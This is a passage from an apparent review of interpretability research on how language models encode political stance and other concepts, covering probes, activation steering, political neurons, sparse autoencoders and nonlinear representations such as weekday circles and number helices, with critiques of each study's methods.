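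Tam notes that Rand Paul tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, and that such a tweet carries no partisan signal. A probe can still label it correctly if it was trained on the same greeting from earlier years. Since the dataset includes account names, Tam could have kept each author's tweets together in either the training set or the test set. The remaining AUC would then not have depended on recognising people.

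Tam argues that the model holds far more partisan information than its answers show. The probe's AUC of 0.935 would correspond to about 86% accuracy if its scores were normally distributed within each party and the parties were equally common, which is well above the 64.4% accuracy of the model's own guesses. But the probe was trained on some 150,000 labelled tweets, probably by the same people whose tweets were used to test it, whereas the model was given no examples. Some of the gap must therefore reflect what the probe learned from the labels. The comparison does not establish that the model uses the extra information "implicitly", as Tam suggests.

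Tam studied what makes up the direction by training sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features. In her first attempts, more than 27,000 of the 32,768 features were active at once on average, too many for a sparse representation, so she switched to a type that allows only 64. At layer 18, a probe on these features had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for the full activations. The difference had almost disappeared by the last layer.

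Of the ten features with the most weight in the probe, five had a recognisable political theme. One responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all Republican. Another responded to voting rights and the defence of democracy, and its top 30 tweets were all Democratic. A sixth feature responded to heated language from both parties almost equally. These features seem to reflect the subjects each party favours at least as much as the positions it takes. A tweet about voting rights is more likely to come from a Democrat, whatever it argues, so a large part of the partisan direction could represent topic.

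### Changed opinions and invented quotations

Tam steered the model on 150 prompts by adding or subtracting a vector along the probe's direction, with a length 15% to 30% of the activation's. She also removed the activation's projection onto that direction. The model continued the prompt "Medicare for All would" with comprehensive coverage for every American when steered left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. On raising the minimum wage, it generated text about gains for 41 million workers when steered left and a cost of $1,200 per family when steered right.

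Other examples in the paper fit the pattern less well. Both versions of "Repealing Obamacare would" opposed repeal, one by quoting a Democratic senator and the other by citing medical charities. The left-steered text on enlarging the Supreme Court described enlargement as a grave threat to democracy. Tam describes the changes as systematic, but she does not report how many of the 150 cases shifted in stance as intended, or how often steering along a random direction would have produced the same shift.

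The steered model also attributed invented statements to real people. It credited a Republican congressman with an estimate of the tax increase under Medicare for All, and Barack Obama with remarks at a fundraiser. Tam could not trace the statements, but the speakers usually belonged to the matching political side, and she concludes that the direction encodes who speaks for which side. That is plausible, but it is less clear that steering causes the inventions. The text generated with the partisan direction removed also had a made-up byline, and many prompts read like the start of a news report, which makes quotations more likely. The paper does not report how often unsteered answers contained invented quotations, which would settle the question.

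Steering also changed the responses to some prompts without explicit political content. When asked about the American Dream, the left-steered model mentioned a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, and the right-steered model mentioned a conservative radio programme. Advice on where to move shifted from cities such as Portland and Seattle to Oklahoma City and Omaha. Tam saw no political shift in advice on cars and home energy.

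Removing the direction gave uneven results. The model responded to a prompt about Bernie Sanders with a neutral biographical line, but continued "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam offers three possible explanations: the model is biased to one side throughout its weights, other directions also encode partisanship, or later layers restore the removed information. A simpler explanation is that removing a probe's direction can leave even a one-dimensional concept readable. Using LEACE or removing the mean difference would have been a better test.

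Tam argues more broadly that a model infers its user's politics and reflects them back. Her experiments show that text changes when a researcher steers the activations, but she did not test whether the projection and the answer shift when a user reveals a political identity. She also did not test general ability after steering or removal, although she mentions removal during deployment as a possible remedy for partisan output.

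### Four political axes

These directions all represent politics as a single left–right axis. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used four axes: equality versus markets in economics, globe versus nation in foreign affairs, liberty versus authority in civil matters, and progress versus tradition in society. They had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements for each of 970 news headlines, about 10,000 statements in all. Both statements in a pair are about the same event, so a probe cannot tell them apart by topic. It could still tell them apart by wording, because GPT-4o wrote them from lists of typical terms such as "wealth redistribution" and "deregulation".

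At the best layer, linear probes on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion weights had an average accuracy of 92% to 96% over the four axes. Accuracy with the mean difference ranged from 64% in the weakest model to 92% in Llama 3 8B, where the probe reached 96%. Tam found a much larger gap between the two methods in a closely related model. Noise may explain the contrast, since a probe has less unrelated variation to cancel when the two sides write about the same events. The comparison is only suggestive, because the statements are also more explicit than most tweets.

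The civil axis had the lowest accuracy in all eight models, which may be partly due to its labels. Hu and colleagues place guns on this axis and list regulation among the terms for authority, which they count as right-wing. In American politics, however, support for regulating guns comes mostly from the left.

Hu and colleagues compared their directions in Llama 3 8B to check whether the axes are separate. The directions for economic equality (left) and civil authority (right) had a cosine of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 by layer 28, from which they conclude that the model gradually disentangles the concepts. Their method finds the main line of variation without using the labels, so at an early layer both directions may follow something unrelated to politics. Their test on statements from political questionnaires is more persuasive, because probes for single axes stayed accurate while a probe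 for one overall left–right axis got worse. The questionnaires included the one from which they had taken the four axes, so the test was not fully independent.

Steering along an axis worked at moderate strengths. When Mistral 7B was asked whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth, steering at a strength of 2 made its answers more critical to the left and enthusiastic to the right. At 2.5, the model produced a string of phrases like "fully support agree agree". Its answers on some topics, including health care, were hard to steer.

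In the same paper, Hu and colleagues translated the activations at each layer into the words they would favour if the model stopped there. When they steered the model to the right on a question about taxing the rich, the middle layers favoured negative words, as intended. The last two layers then switched to "subject", which leads the model to avoid the question by calling it subjective. Judging by that answer alone, a reader would conclude that the steering had no effect.

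### Other languages

A political direction that also works in Turkish should be more than a list of English catchwords. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) began by measuring the leanings of seven models in 14 languages with the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. Larger models were generally further to the libertarian left, but answers in Turkish and Slovenian tended to be more centrist or right-leaning than answers in English.

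One study tested steering on a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, in five languages. It used 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts to find the attention heads that best separated the two, then steered 256 of those heads along the difference in means. English answers moved in the intended direction for all 11 wordings of the prompt. The English directions also shifted answers in the other languages, which is good evidence that they capture more than English vocabulary.

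The price was a rise in useless answers, meaning refusals or replies that did not address the question. At a steering strength of 25, these were the average numbers out of 62:

| Language | Without steering | Steered to conservative | Steered to liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

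When the model was steered to the liberal side in Turkish, over half of its answers were useless, so its new position on the compass is based on fewer than 30 statements. Gurgurov and colleagues describe the technique as minimally invasive. The English figures support that description, but those for the other languages show that a setting that looks harmless in one language can be harmful in another, and that the harm can depend on the direction of steering.

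### Other countries

Directions trained on the US Congress predict ideology less accurately in other political systems. Kim and colleagues applied their Llama 2 probes to 411 parties outside the United States and compared the results with left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, a database of party positions. The overall rank correlation was 0.53. It was 0.92 in New Zealand and Australia, 0.88 in Canada and 0.85 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. The figures for individual countries are uncertain because each country has few parties. Still, the highest correlations were in English-speaking countries, perhaps because their politics is more like that of the United States or because the model's training data contain more about their parties.

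Nourji (2026), in a thesis at Brown University, applies the approach to the European Parliament and asks whether the heads that best predict ideology there are the same ones that best predict it in Congress. The comparison is sensible because the European Parliament has many parties, so a probe cannot succeed by sorting its members into two camps. But overlap between the heads would not prove that the model uses one common scale, because a head's output in Llama 2 has 128 numbers and can contain different directions for American and European ideology.

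### Tasks other than writing

A direction that changes the tone of an essay might not affect other political judgements. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered a model along directions from DW-NOMINATE probes in three tasks: detecting political bias in texts, simulating voters' choices and rewriting biased statements neutrally. The directions carried over well to detecting bias but less well to simulating votes. Zhang concludes that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures. Steering also affected liberal and conservative outputs differently.

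The uneven results on voting may arise because votes and bias judgements depend on different structures in the model, but training could also explain them. Developers often train chat models to be careful about elections, and a model that has learned not to favour a candidate could respond less to steering even if votes and bias judgements depend on the same direction. In a master's thesis that extends this work, Zhang (2026) also attributes the uneven results to such training. Researchers could test this by comparing a chat model with the version from before this training. If steering shifts the simulated votes in the earlier version, the training is the better explanation.

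### Ideology, party and topic

The strongest evidence is for a representation of which political camp a person, outlet or text belongs to. This concept is coarser than ideology but broader than party membership, which alone cannot explain why probes trained on lawmakers also rank news outlets. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters represent political camp linearly, and shifting their activations along a direction that represents it often changes the side they take.

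The evidence that models represent ideology as a matter of degree comes mainly from the order of lawmakers within each party, where we can infer a correlation of perhaps 0.4 to 0.5. The tweets provide no evidence on this because they are labeled only by party. Kim and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone could compute the correlations for Democrats and Republicans separately and check whether they remain after controlling for how well known each lawmaker is.

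Topic is the most serious problem for Tam's direction, because members of Congress choose what to tweet about and the two parties choose different topics. The paired statements used by Hu and colleagues avoid this problem, and their results make it likely that models also represent stance. But no one has yet trained a probe on such pairs about one set of issues and tested it on real politicians' words about another, with no author in both the training and test data. A probe that passed this test would be very unlikely to rely on topic or on recognising the author, though it might still be detecting party.

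## Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A direction like Tam's partisan one can mix topic with stance, and it can give weight to thousands of numbers. If a handful of neurons represented a concept instead, researchers could inspect those neurons or protect them during training and leave the rest of the model alone. They have looked for such small units among the model's own neurons and among the features that sparse autoencoders learn.

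### Probes limited to a few neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how widely a concept is spread across neurons using k-sparse probes, which are linear probes with at most k nonzero weights. If a probe with k = 1 does as well as one with k = 256, a single neuron is enough for the probe. If the score keeps rising as k grows, the information is spread across many neurons.

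Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer with 4,096 neurons has about 8 million possible pairs and 11 billion triples. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the concept. They then either computed the provably best small set from these or refitted the probe repeatedly, each time dropping the neurons with the smallest weights. They did this for over 100 concepts, from parts of speech to people's occupations, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

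"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" searched early layers for neurons that respond to 21 compound terms such as "social security", but not to "social" or "security" in other phrases. Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly. On a wider sample of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons distinguished the term from those phrases. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security" and for a hundred other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase. This is superposition in actual neurons, and it works well here because only one phrase can end at a given position.

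Middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond to only one kind of text, such as French, US patent documents or Go code. One was active on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the French neuron at zero, the smallest model's prediction error on French rose by 8%, with little change elsewhere. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, switching off one French neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. So a neuron can detect French very well even if the model barely depends on it.

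On average, probes needed fewer neurons per concept in larger models. Programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, but parts of speech and compound terms hardly changed. Some concepts may also split into narrower ones in larger models. A small model might use one neuron for capital letters, while a larger one might use separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model.

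Splitting makes the results ambiguous. If one neuron detects immigration poorly and ten together detect it well, each of the ten may respond to several unrelated things, or each may respond to one part of the topic, such as asylum, visas or border patrols. Checking which neurons are active together helps distinguish these cases, since specialised neurons would mostly be active on different texts.

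The choice of comparison texts matters just as much. One neuron distinguished the titles of research papers from random other text with an F1 score above 0.95. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged examples that are correct, with recall, the share of true examples that the probe flags.) But less than half of the neuron's activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. Similarly, a dataset containing only the names of politicians and other people cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for anything political.

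### Political neurons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, applied the idea of dedicated neurons to the problem that retraining a model's stance on one political topic also shifts its stance on others. A model retrained to take right-wing positions on race, for example, also changes its positions on the economy. They suspected that some neurons control stance on every topic and others on only one.

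They worked with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and a dataset of about 6,000 questions with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. The questions cover crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science. For each topic, they trained one copy of the model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. They then ran both copies on the same text and compared each neuron's activations at every token of the response:

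score = √[sum of (right copy's activation − left copy's activation)² / number of tokens]

If a neuron's activations differ by 1, 1 and 4 on three tokens, its score is √(18/3) ≈ 2.4. Using a 5% selection threshold, Zhang and colleagues picked out a set of high-scoring neurons for each of six topics. They called the neurons that appeared in all six sets "general political neurons" and the others in each set "topic-specific". The general neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and the topic-specific ones about 0.65%. Most were in the top layers.

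To test what these neurons do, the researchers recorded the neurons' activations in the right-leaning copy and patched them into the original model while it wrote its answers. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer left (−1) or right (1), with no neutral option. The original Llama 3.1 8B's answers averaged between −0.78 and −0.21, depending on the topic. Patching the general neurons moved the average to the right on all six topics, while patching the topic-specific neurons mainly moved it on the matching topic.

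The patches clearly carry political content, but the neurons may not store a political stance. Activations near the output largely determine the next word, so copying them from a right-leaning model may transfer only that model's choice of words. Patching an equal number of other neurons from the same layers would be a useful control.

### Freezing the general neurons

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the models on right-leaning answers about one topic while keeping the output weights of the general neurons fixed, a method they call InhibitFT. They measured spillover as the root mean square change in stance on the other five topics, compared with the original model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

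| Topic of training | Ordinary training | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 |

The paper gives the average reduction in spillover as about 20% for each of the four models. For three of them, this matches the absolute drop in percentage points, such as from 0.63 to 0.42 in Llama 3.1 8B. Relative to the original spillover, the drop is between 33% and 40% across the four models. Freezing random neurons did not help Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of neurons matters. Spillover fell by nearly half after training on crime but by only 8% after training on science.

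The numbers of neurons deserve less weight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds together make up roughly 5% of the model, but that total comes from their 5% selection threshold, because the general neurons and a topic's leftover neurons together are exactly the set selected for that topic. A 10% threshold would have made the total 10%.

The overlap is too large to be chance, because 87% of the neurons selected for one topic were selected for all six, while six random selections of 5% would share only one neuron in 64 million. However, the score does not adjust for how much a neuron's activation normally varies, so neurons with large activations may score highly after any kind of retraining. Training one copy of the model on formal answers and another on casual answers to the same questions would show how many of the "general political" neurons are related to politics.

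The label "topic-specific" is also too strong. The method removes only neurons shared by all six topics, so a neuron selected for every topic except science counts as specific to each of the other five. This might explain why patching the "topic-specific" neurons also affected other topics slightly, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questions overlap. A stricter definition would keep only neurons selected for a single topic.

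The experiments also do not show that the models kept their general ability. Zhang and colleagues report "no loss in overall utility" based on two scores for the political answers. They judge grammar using CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and relevance to the question using MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. After training on crime, for instance, freezing the general neurons changed Llama 3.1 8B's grammar score from 0.040 to 0.037 and its relevance score from 0.081 to 0.089. Neither score tests knowledge, mathematics or reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also compare the scores with those from ordinary political retraining, not with those from the original model, so the comparison cannot reveal damage that both kinds of retraining cause.

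For crime, spillover fell from 0.608 at a threshold of 2.5% to 0.433 at 5%, then rose to 0.703 at 25%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to a less precise separation of the two kinds of neuron. But raising the threshold only adds to the set of frozen neurons, so imprecision alone is an odd explanation. Perhaps training shifts more of the change into the weights that are not frozen.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

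If neurons respond to several unrelated things, a natural next step is to look for directions that do not. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Tam used to take apart her partisan direction, learns a long list of such directions, its features. The network has one layer that computes the strength of each feature and another that adds the features back up:

strengths: z = σ(hW₁ + b₁)

reconstruction: ĥ = zW₂ + b₂

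Here h is the activation, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. Each row of W₂ is the direction of one feature. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe, the function σ sets a strength to zero unless it reaches that feature's learned threshold. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of features with nonzero strength)

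The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second charges a price λ for every feature in use.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features: "immigration" with direction (1, 0), "guns" with (0, 1), and "court rulings" with (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.8, 2.4) equals 3 times "court rulings", but it also equals 1.8 times "immigration" plus 2.4 times "guns". If the penalty is λ = 0.05 per active feature, it totals 0.05 for the first reconstruction and 0.10 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

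The first layer can find this answer by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. With thresholds of 1.9, 2.5 and 2.9, only "court rulings" exceeds its threshold. For the activation (2, 0.1), the dot products are 2, 0.1 and 1.28, so only "immigration" does. The reconstruction is (2, 0), which omits the 0.1. Keeping it would have required a second feature and raised the total loss from 0.06 to 0.10. Weak signals can therefore be missing from the features even if the model uses them.

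People can also steer with a feature by fixing its strength at a chosen value α. They put the reconstruction error back afterwards, so the result simplifies to

h′ = h + (α − z) × direction of the feature

where z is now the strength of that one feature. Setting "guns" to 5 in the last example changes (2, 0.1) to (2, 5.1). This is ordinary steering, except that the size of the push depends on how strongly the feature was already present.

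Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that activations are sums of directions. Readable features are evidence that this assumption is useful, but an autoencoder built this way will return directions however the model works. Jørgensen and Hansen add that the list of learned features may be incomplete.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. Earlier work had mostly used small models, where the features included simple ones such as words beginning with "w". The best-known feature in Claude responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, in both text and pictures. In its summary of the research, Anthropic reported that the feature was active on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek and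 other languages.

When the researchers turned the feature up, Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge. Anthropic's announcement of a public demonstration described the feature as a "specific combination of neurons", so it was a direction across several neurons rather than a single dedicated neuron. The experiment showed that an unsupervised method could find a direction with a specific, recognisable effect in a large commercial model. The experiment did not include a comparison with a direction fitted to labelled texts about the bridge.

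*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. People name features after the examples that activate them most strongly, but most of this feature's activations had nothing to do with the bridge. Names for neurons can mislead in the same way, and a feature called "immigration" could also be active mostly on other subjects. Checking this requires looking at its weak activations as well as its strongest ones.

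### Features against ordinary probes

If features match a model's real concepts, they should make it easier to detect a concept from few or messy examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, including ones on headlines, grammar, emotions and logical inference. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments with Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, they took the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The competing methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, used the model's activations directly.

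With more than a hundred datasets, feature probes will win on some by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a researcher who tries every method on each dataset, picks the best on development data, and applies it to the test data. They ran the simulation with and without feature probes among the options. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the researcher picked a feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than when feature probes were excluded.

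Kantamneni and colleagues tested feature probes under harder conditions. They cut the training data to as few as 2 examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, feature probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these settings. The probes also often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

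A feature for the phrase "living room" detected it in English with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 after translation into French, where the feature was not active on the phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature worked in many languages, so some features evidently stand for a concept and others for an English expression. The number of features needed also varied. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that recognising politicians took all eight of the features they examined for that task.

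Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for feature probes on one dataset. They combined features from every token of a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token and found that feature probes beat the other methods on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues instead took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, this rose to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Adding an ordinary probe that learns how to weight the tokens lowered the share to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent gain had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

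The features were more useful for inspecting data. One feature active on ungrammatical text often contradicted the labels in CoLA, the grammar dataset that Zhang and colleagues used to score their models' answers. The majority vote of three language models differed from CoLA's labels on 25% of a sample, and on those sentences the single feature matched the vote more often than an ordinary probe did. Another feature, active mainly on punctuation, separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, which revealed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Ordinary probes could also expose both problems, but features come with ready-made descriptions, which saves work. These descriptions can be wrong, however. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

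Kantamneni and colleagues treat their results as one piece of evidence about sparse autoencoders, not as conclusive. They note that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might improve probes only slightly, since ordinary probes already work well.

### Steering, and a reply from 2026

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both detecting concepts and steering with them. The concepts were existing descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, made up of responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept and the model's normal responses as negative examples. The detection test also contained harder negatives that used related words in another sense.

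For steering, a language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 1.2. A zero in any category makes the overall score zero, so a method gets no credit for forcing the concept into an answer that ignores the question.

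Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by retraining the model. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the mean difference at both steering and detection, and the mean difference was among the best methods for detection. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that trains one direction for both tasks, and it was the only activation-based method that came close to prompting and retraining at steering. These results strongly favour using labelled data, even in small amounts. But the concepts came from automatic descriptions, so a feature with a wrong description would have failed the test even if it steered perfectly towards something else.

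Jørgensen and Hansen based their partial rebuttal on that weakness. They replaced the descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, including one on politics. For example, they might count a feature as predicting the tag "baseball" whenever it is active on more than 20% of a post's tokens. They scored these predictions against the actual tags with an F1 score adjusted for how common each tag is. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that a separate measure rated as poor for steering, and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

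Steering with these features in Gemma 2 9B performed almost as well as LoRA, which retrains a model with little compute by learning small additions to its weights, but worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is true, but prompting is still the better choice for someone who wants a model to discuss a topic such as baseball.

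The more important limitation is that Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the concepts that features matched best, whereas Wu and colleagues started from fixed lists of concepts. Their result shows that well-chosen features can steer much better than the 2025 figures suggested, but not that a person who starts with a particular concept, such as support for immigration, will find a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that features from less sparse autoencoders could steer well, contrary to earlier work.

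### Choosing a way to locate a topic

For someone who has labelled texts, a fitted direction is the best starting point. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the mean difference beat sparse autoencoder features with only 144 examples. Fitting a direction also doesn't require searching through a list of features, and paired texts can help separate topic from stance.

Single neurons are a sensible place to look for broad contexts such as a language or a type of document, especially in middle layers. They are also useful for restricting retraining, since researchers can freeze a neuron's weights directly. For a topic like immigration, which may divide into many subtopics, the neurons found will depend heavily on the comparison texts and the chosen cut-off.

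Learned features are most useful when researchers don't know what to label or why a fitted direction works. For example, splitting Tam's partisan probe into features revealed themes, such as taxes and voting rights, that were not visible in its single score. A researcher could split an immigration probe the same way, then test the leading features on French texts and on articles that mention borders in other contexts.

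## Counterexamples to linearity

A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as sums of single directions, so it may split a multidimensional concept across several of them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such concepts by grouping features that point in similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group responded to days of the week and another to months. In plots of the activations reconstructed from each group, the days and the months each formed a circle in calendar order.

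### Days of the week on a circle

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day d at the angle 360° × d/7. Its two coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. Monday is at (1, 0), each following day is 51.4 degrees further round, and Sunday ends up next to Monday. Adding days modulo seven, which means starting again at 0 after 6, then amounts to adding angles. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees and two days are worth 102.9, so the sum is 360 degrees, which is Monday again. In coordinates, the rule for the cosine is

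cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

For Saturday plus two days, the rule gives 0.05 + 0.95 = 1. The rule multiplies coordinates, so a network that used it would need its nonlinear parts to compute the products.

Two linear probes can recover a day's position on the circle, one for the cosine and one for the sine. No linear probe can recover the day's number, because the projection of a circle onto any direction rises along one half and falls along the other. The best linear formula would explain 66% of the variance in the seven numbers, so a researcher could easily mistake the relationship for a noisy line. A yes-or-no probe for Monday would work perfectly, since the projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and lower for the rest. The days are therefore linear, in that linear formulas can read them from a plane, but they are not one-dimensional.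 Engels and colleagues adopted this distinction after a debate about the first version of their paper, which was titled "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear".

Two coordinates could also represent two separate concepts, like latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues count a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A circle meets this test because one coordinate nearly determines the other.

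To test whether models use the circle, they wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. At the token for the day, they moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the scores of the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Later layers therefore use the circle to determine which day the question starts from. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly.

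### What the circle is for

This intervention doesn't show that the models rotate the circle to find the answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. They took the part of the activation that holds the sum in questions about months and copied it into ordinary addition prompts. The patched model output different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, which both mean September, so the model had not yet wrapped the sum around the year. In over 60% of cases, the patched model gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100. The sum forms at layer 18, and a circle for the answer appears at the same position only in layers 22 to 25.

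It is also doubtful that positions between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moves Mistral's activation towards Tuesday, as if the circle tracked time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push off the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

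Expressions of doubt did not fill the gaps either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stayed near one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. This looks more like seven overlapping directions, with the length along each reflecting how strongly the text indicates that day. If so, the original idea of a concept as a direction fits weekdays better than a continuous ring does. Gupta and colleagues caution that there are only seven weekdays, so a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently.

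### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have both a size and digits that repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models represent a number a by a weighted sum of fixed vectors, whose weights are

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first weight grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair describes a circle that repeats every T numbers. On the circle for T = 10, 7, 27 and 87 fall on the same point, so position on that circle identifies the last digit. A line combined with one circle is a helix, and this representation combines one line with four circles. Linear probes can read each of these weights, so this is another multidimensional linear representation. A probe trained only to predict a number's size would find just the line.

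Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the activations of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They then ran a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's value for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The score rose by 7.21 with the helix and by 8.34 with the real activation. It rose by 6.13 when they kept only the nine directions in which the activations varied most, and by 3.09 with a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

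However, the helix captures only part of the representation. When GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, the fitted helix raised the score by 5.16, while the nine directions of greatest variation raised it by 6.65. The helix also did worse than those directions on whole-number division and on a simple equation.

### Position stored by magnitude

The clearest counterexample to linearity comes from networks much smaller than language models. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. These networks read one symbol at a time and keep a single running vector. The smallest ones, with vectors of 48 and 64 numbers, gave each symbol one direction and stored its position in the sequence as the magnitude of the vector.

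Suppose there are two symbols, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the network multiplies them by 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in the first, second and third positions. The sequence A, B, A becomes

(1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest part is A, so the network outputs A and subtracts (1, 0). The largest part of the remainder, (0.01, 0.1), is B, and subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves the final A. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

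No linear probe can read the second symbol from this vector, because no single threshold on the first number separates A (0.10, 0.11, 1.10 or 1.11) from B (0.00, 0.01, 1.00 or 1.01). The second number adds no information, since it is always 1.11 minus the first. Using magnitudes also reduces the number of directions needed. A separate direction for every symbol in every position would require 270 directions, with up to nine present at once, which makes superposition difficult in 64 dimensions.

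Csordás and colleagues tried to change chosen symbols in the stored sequence in three ways. Two of them replaced part of the vector, assuming either that each position has its own set of dimensions or that each pair of neighbouring symbols does. The "onion" method adds the difference between the new and the old symbol, scaled for the position. These are the shares of attempts in which the network then output exactly the intended sequence:

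| Numbers in the vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

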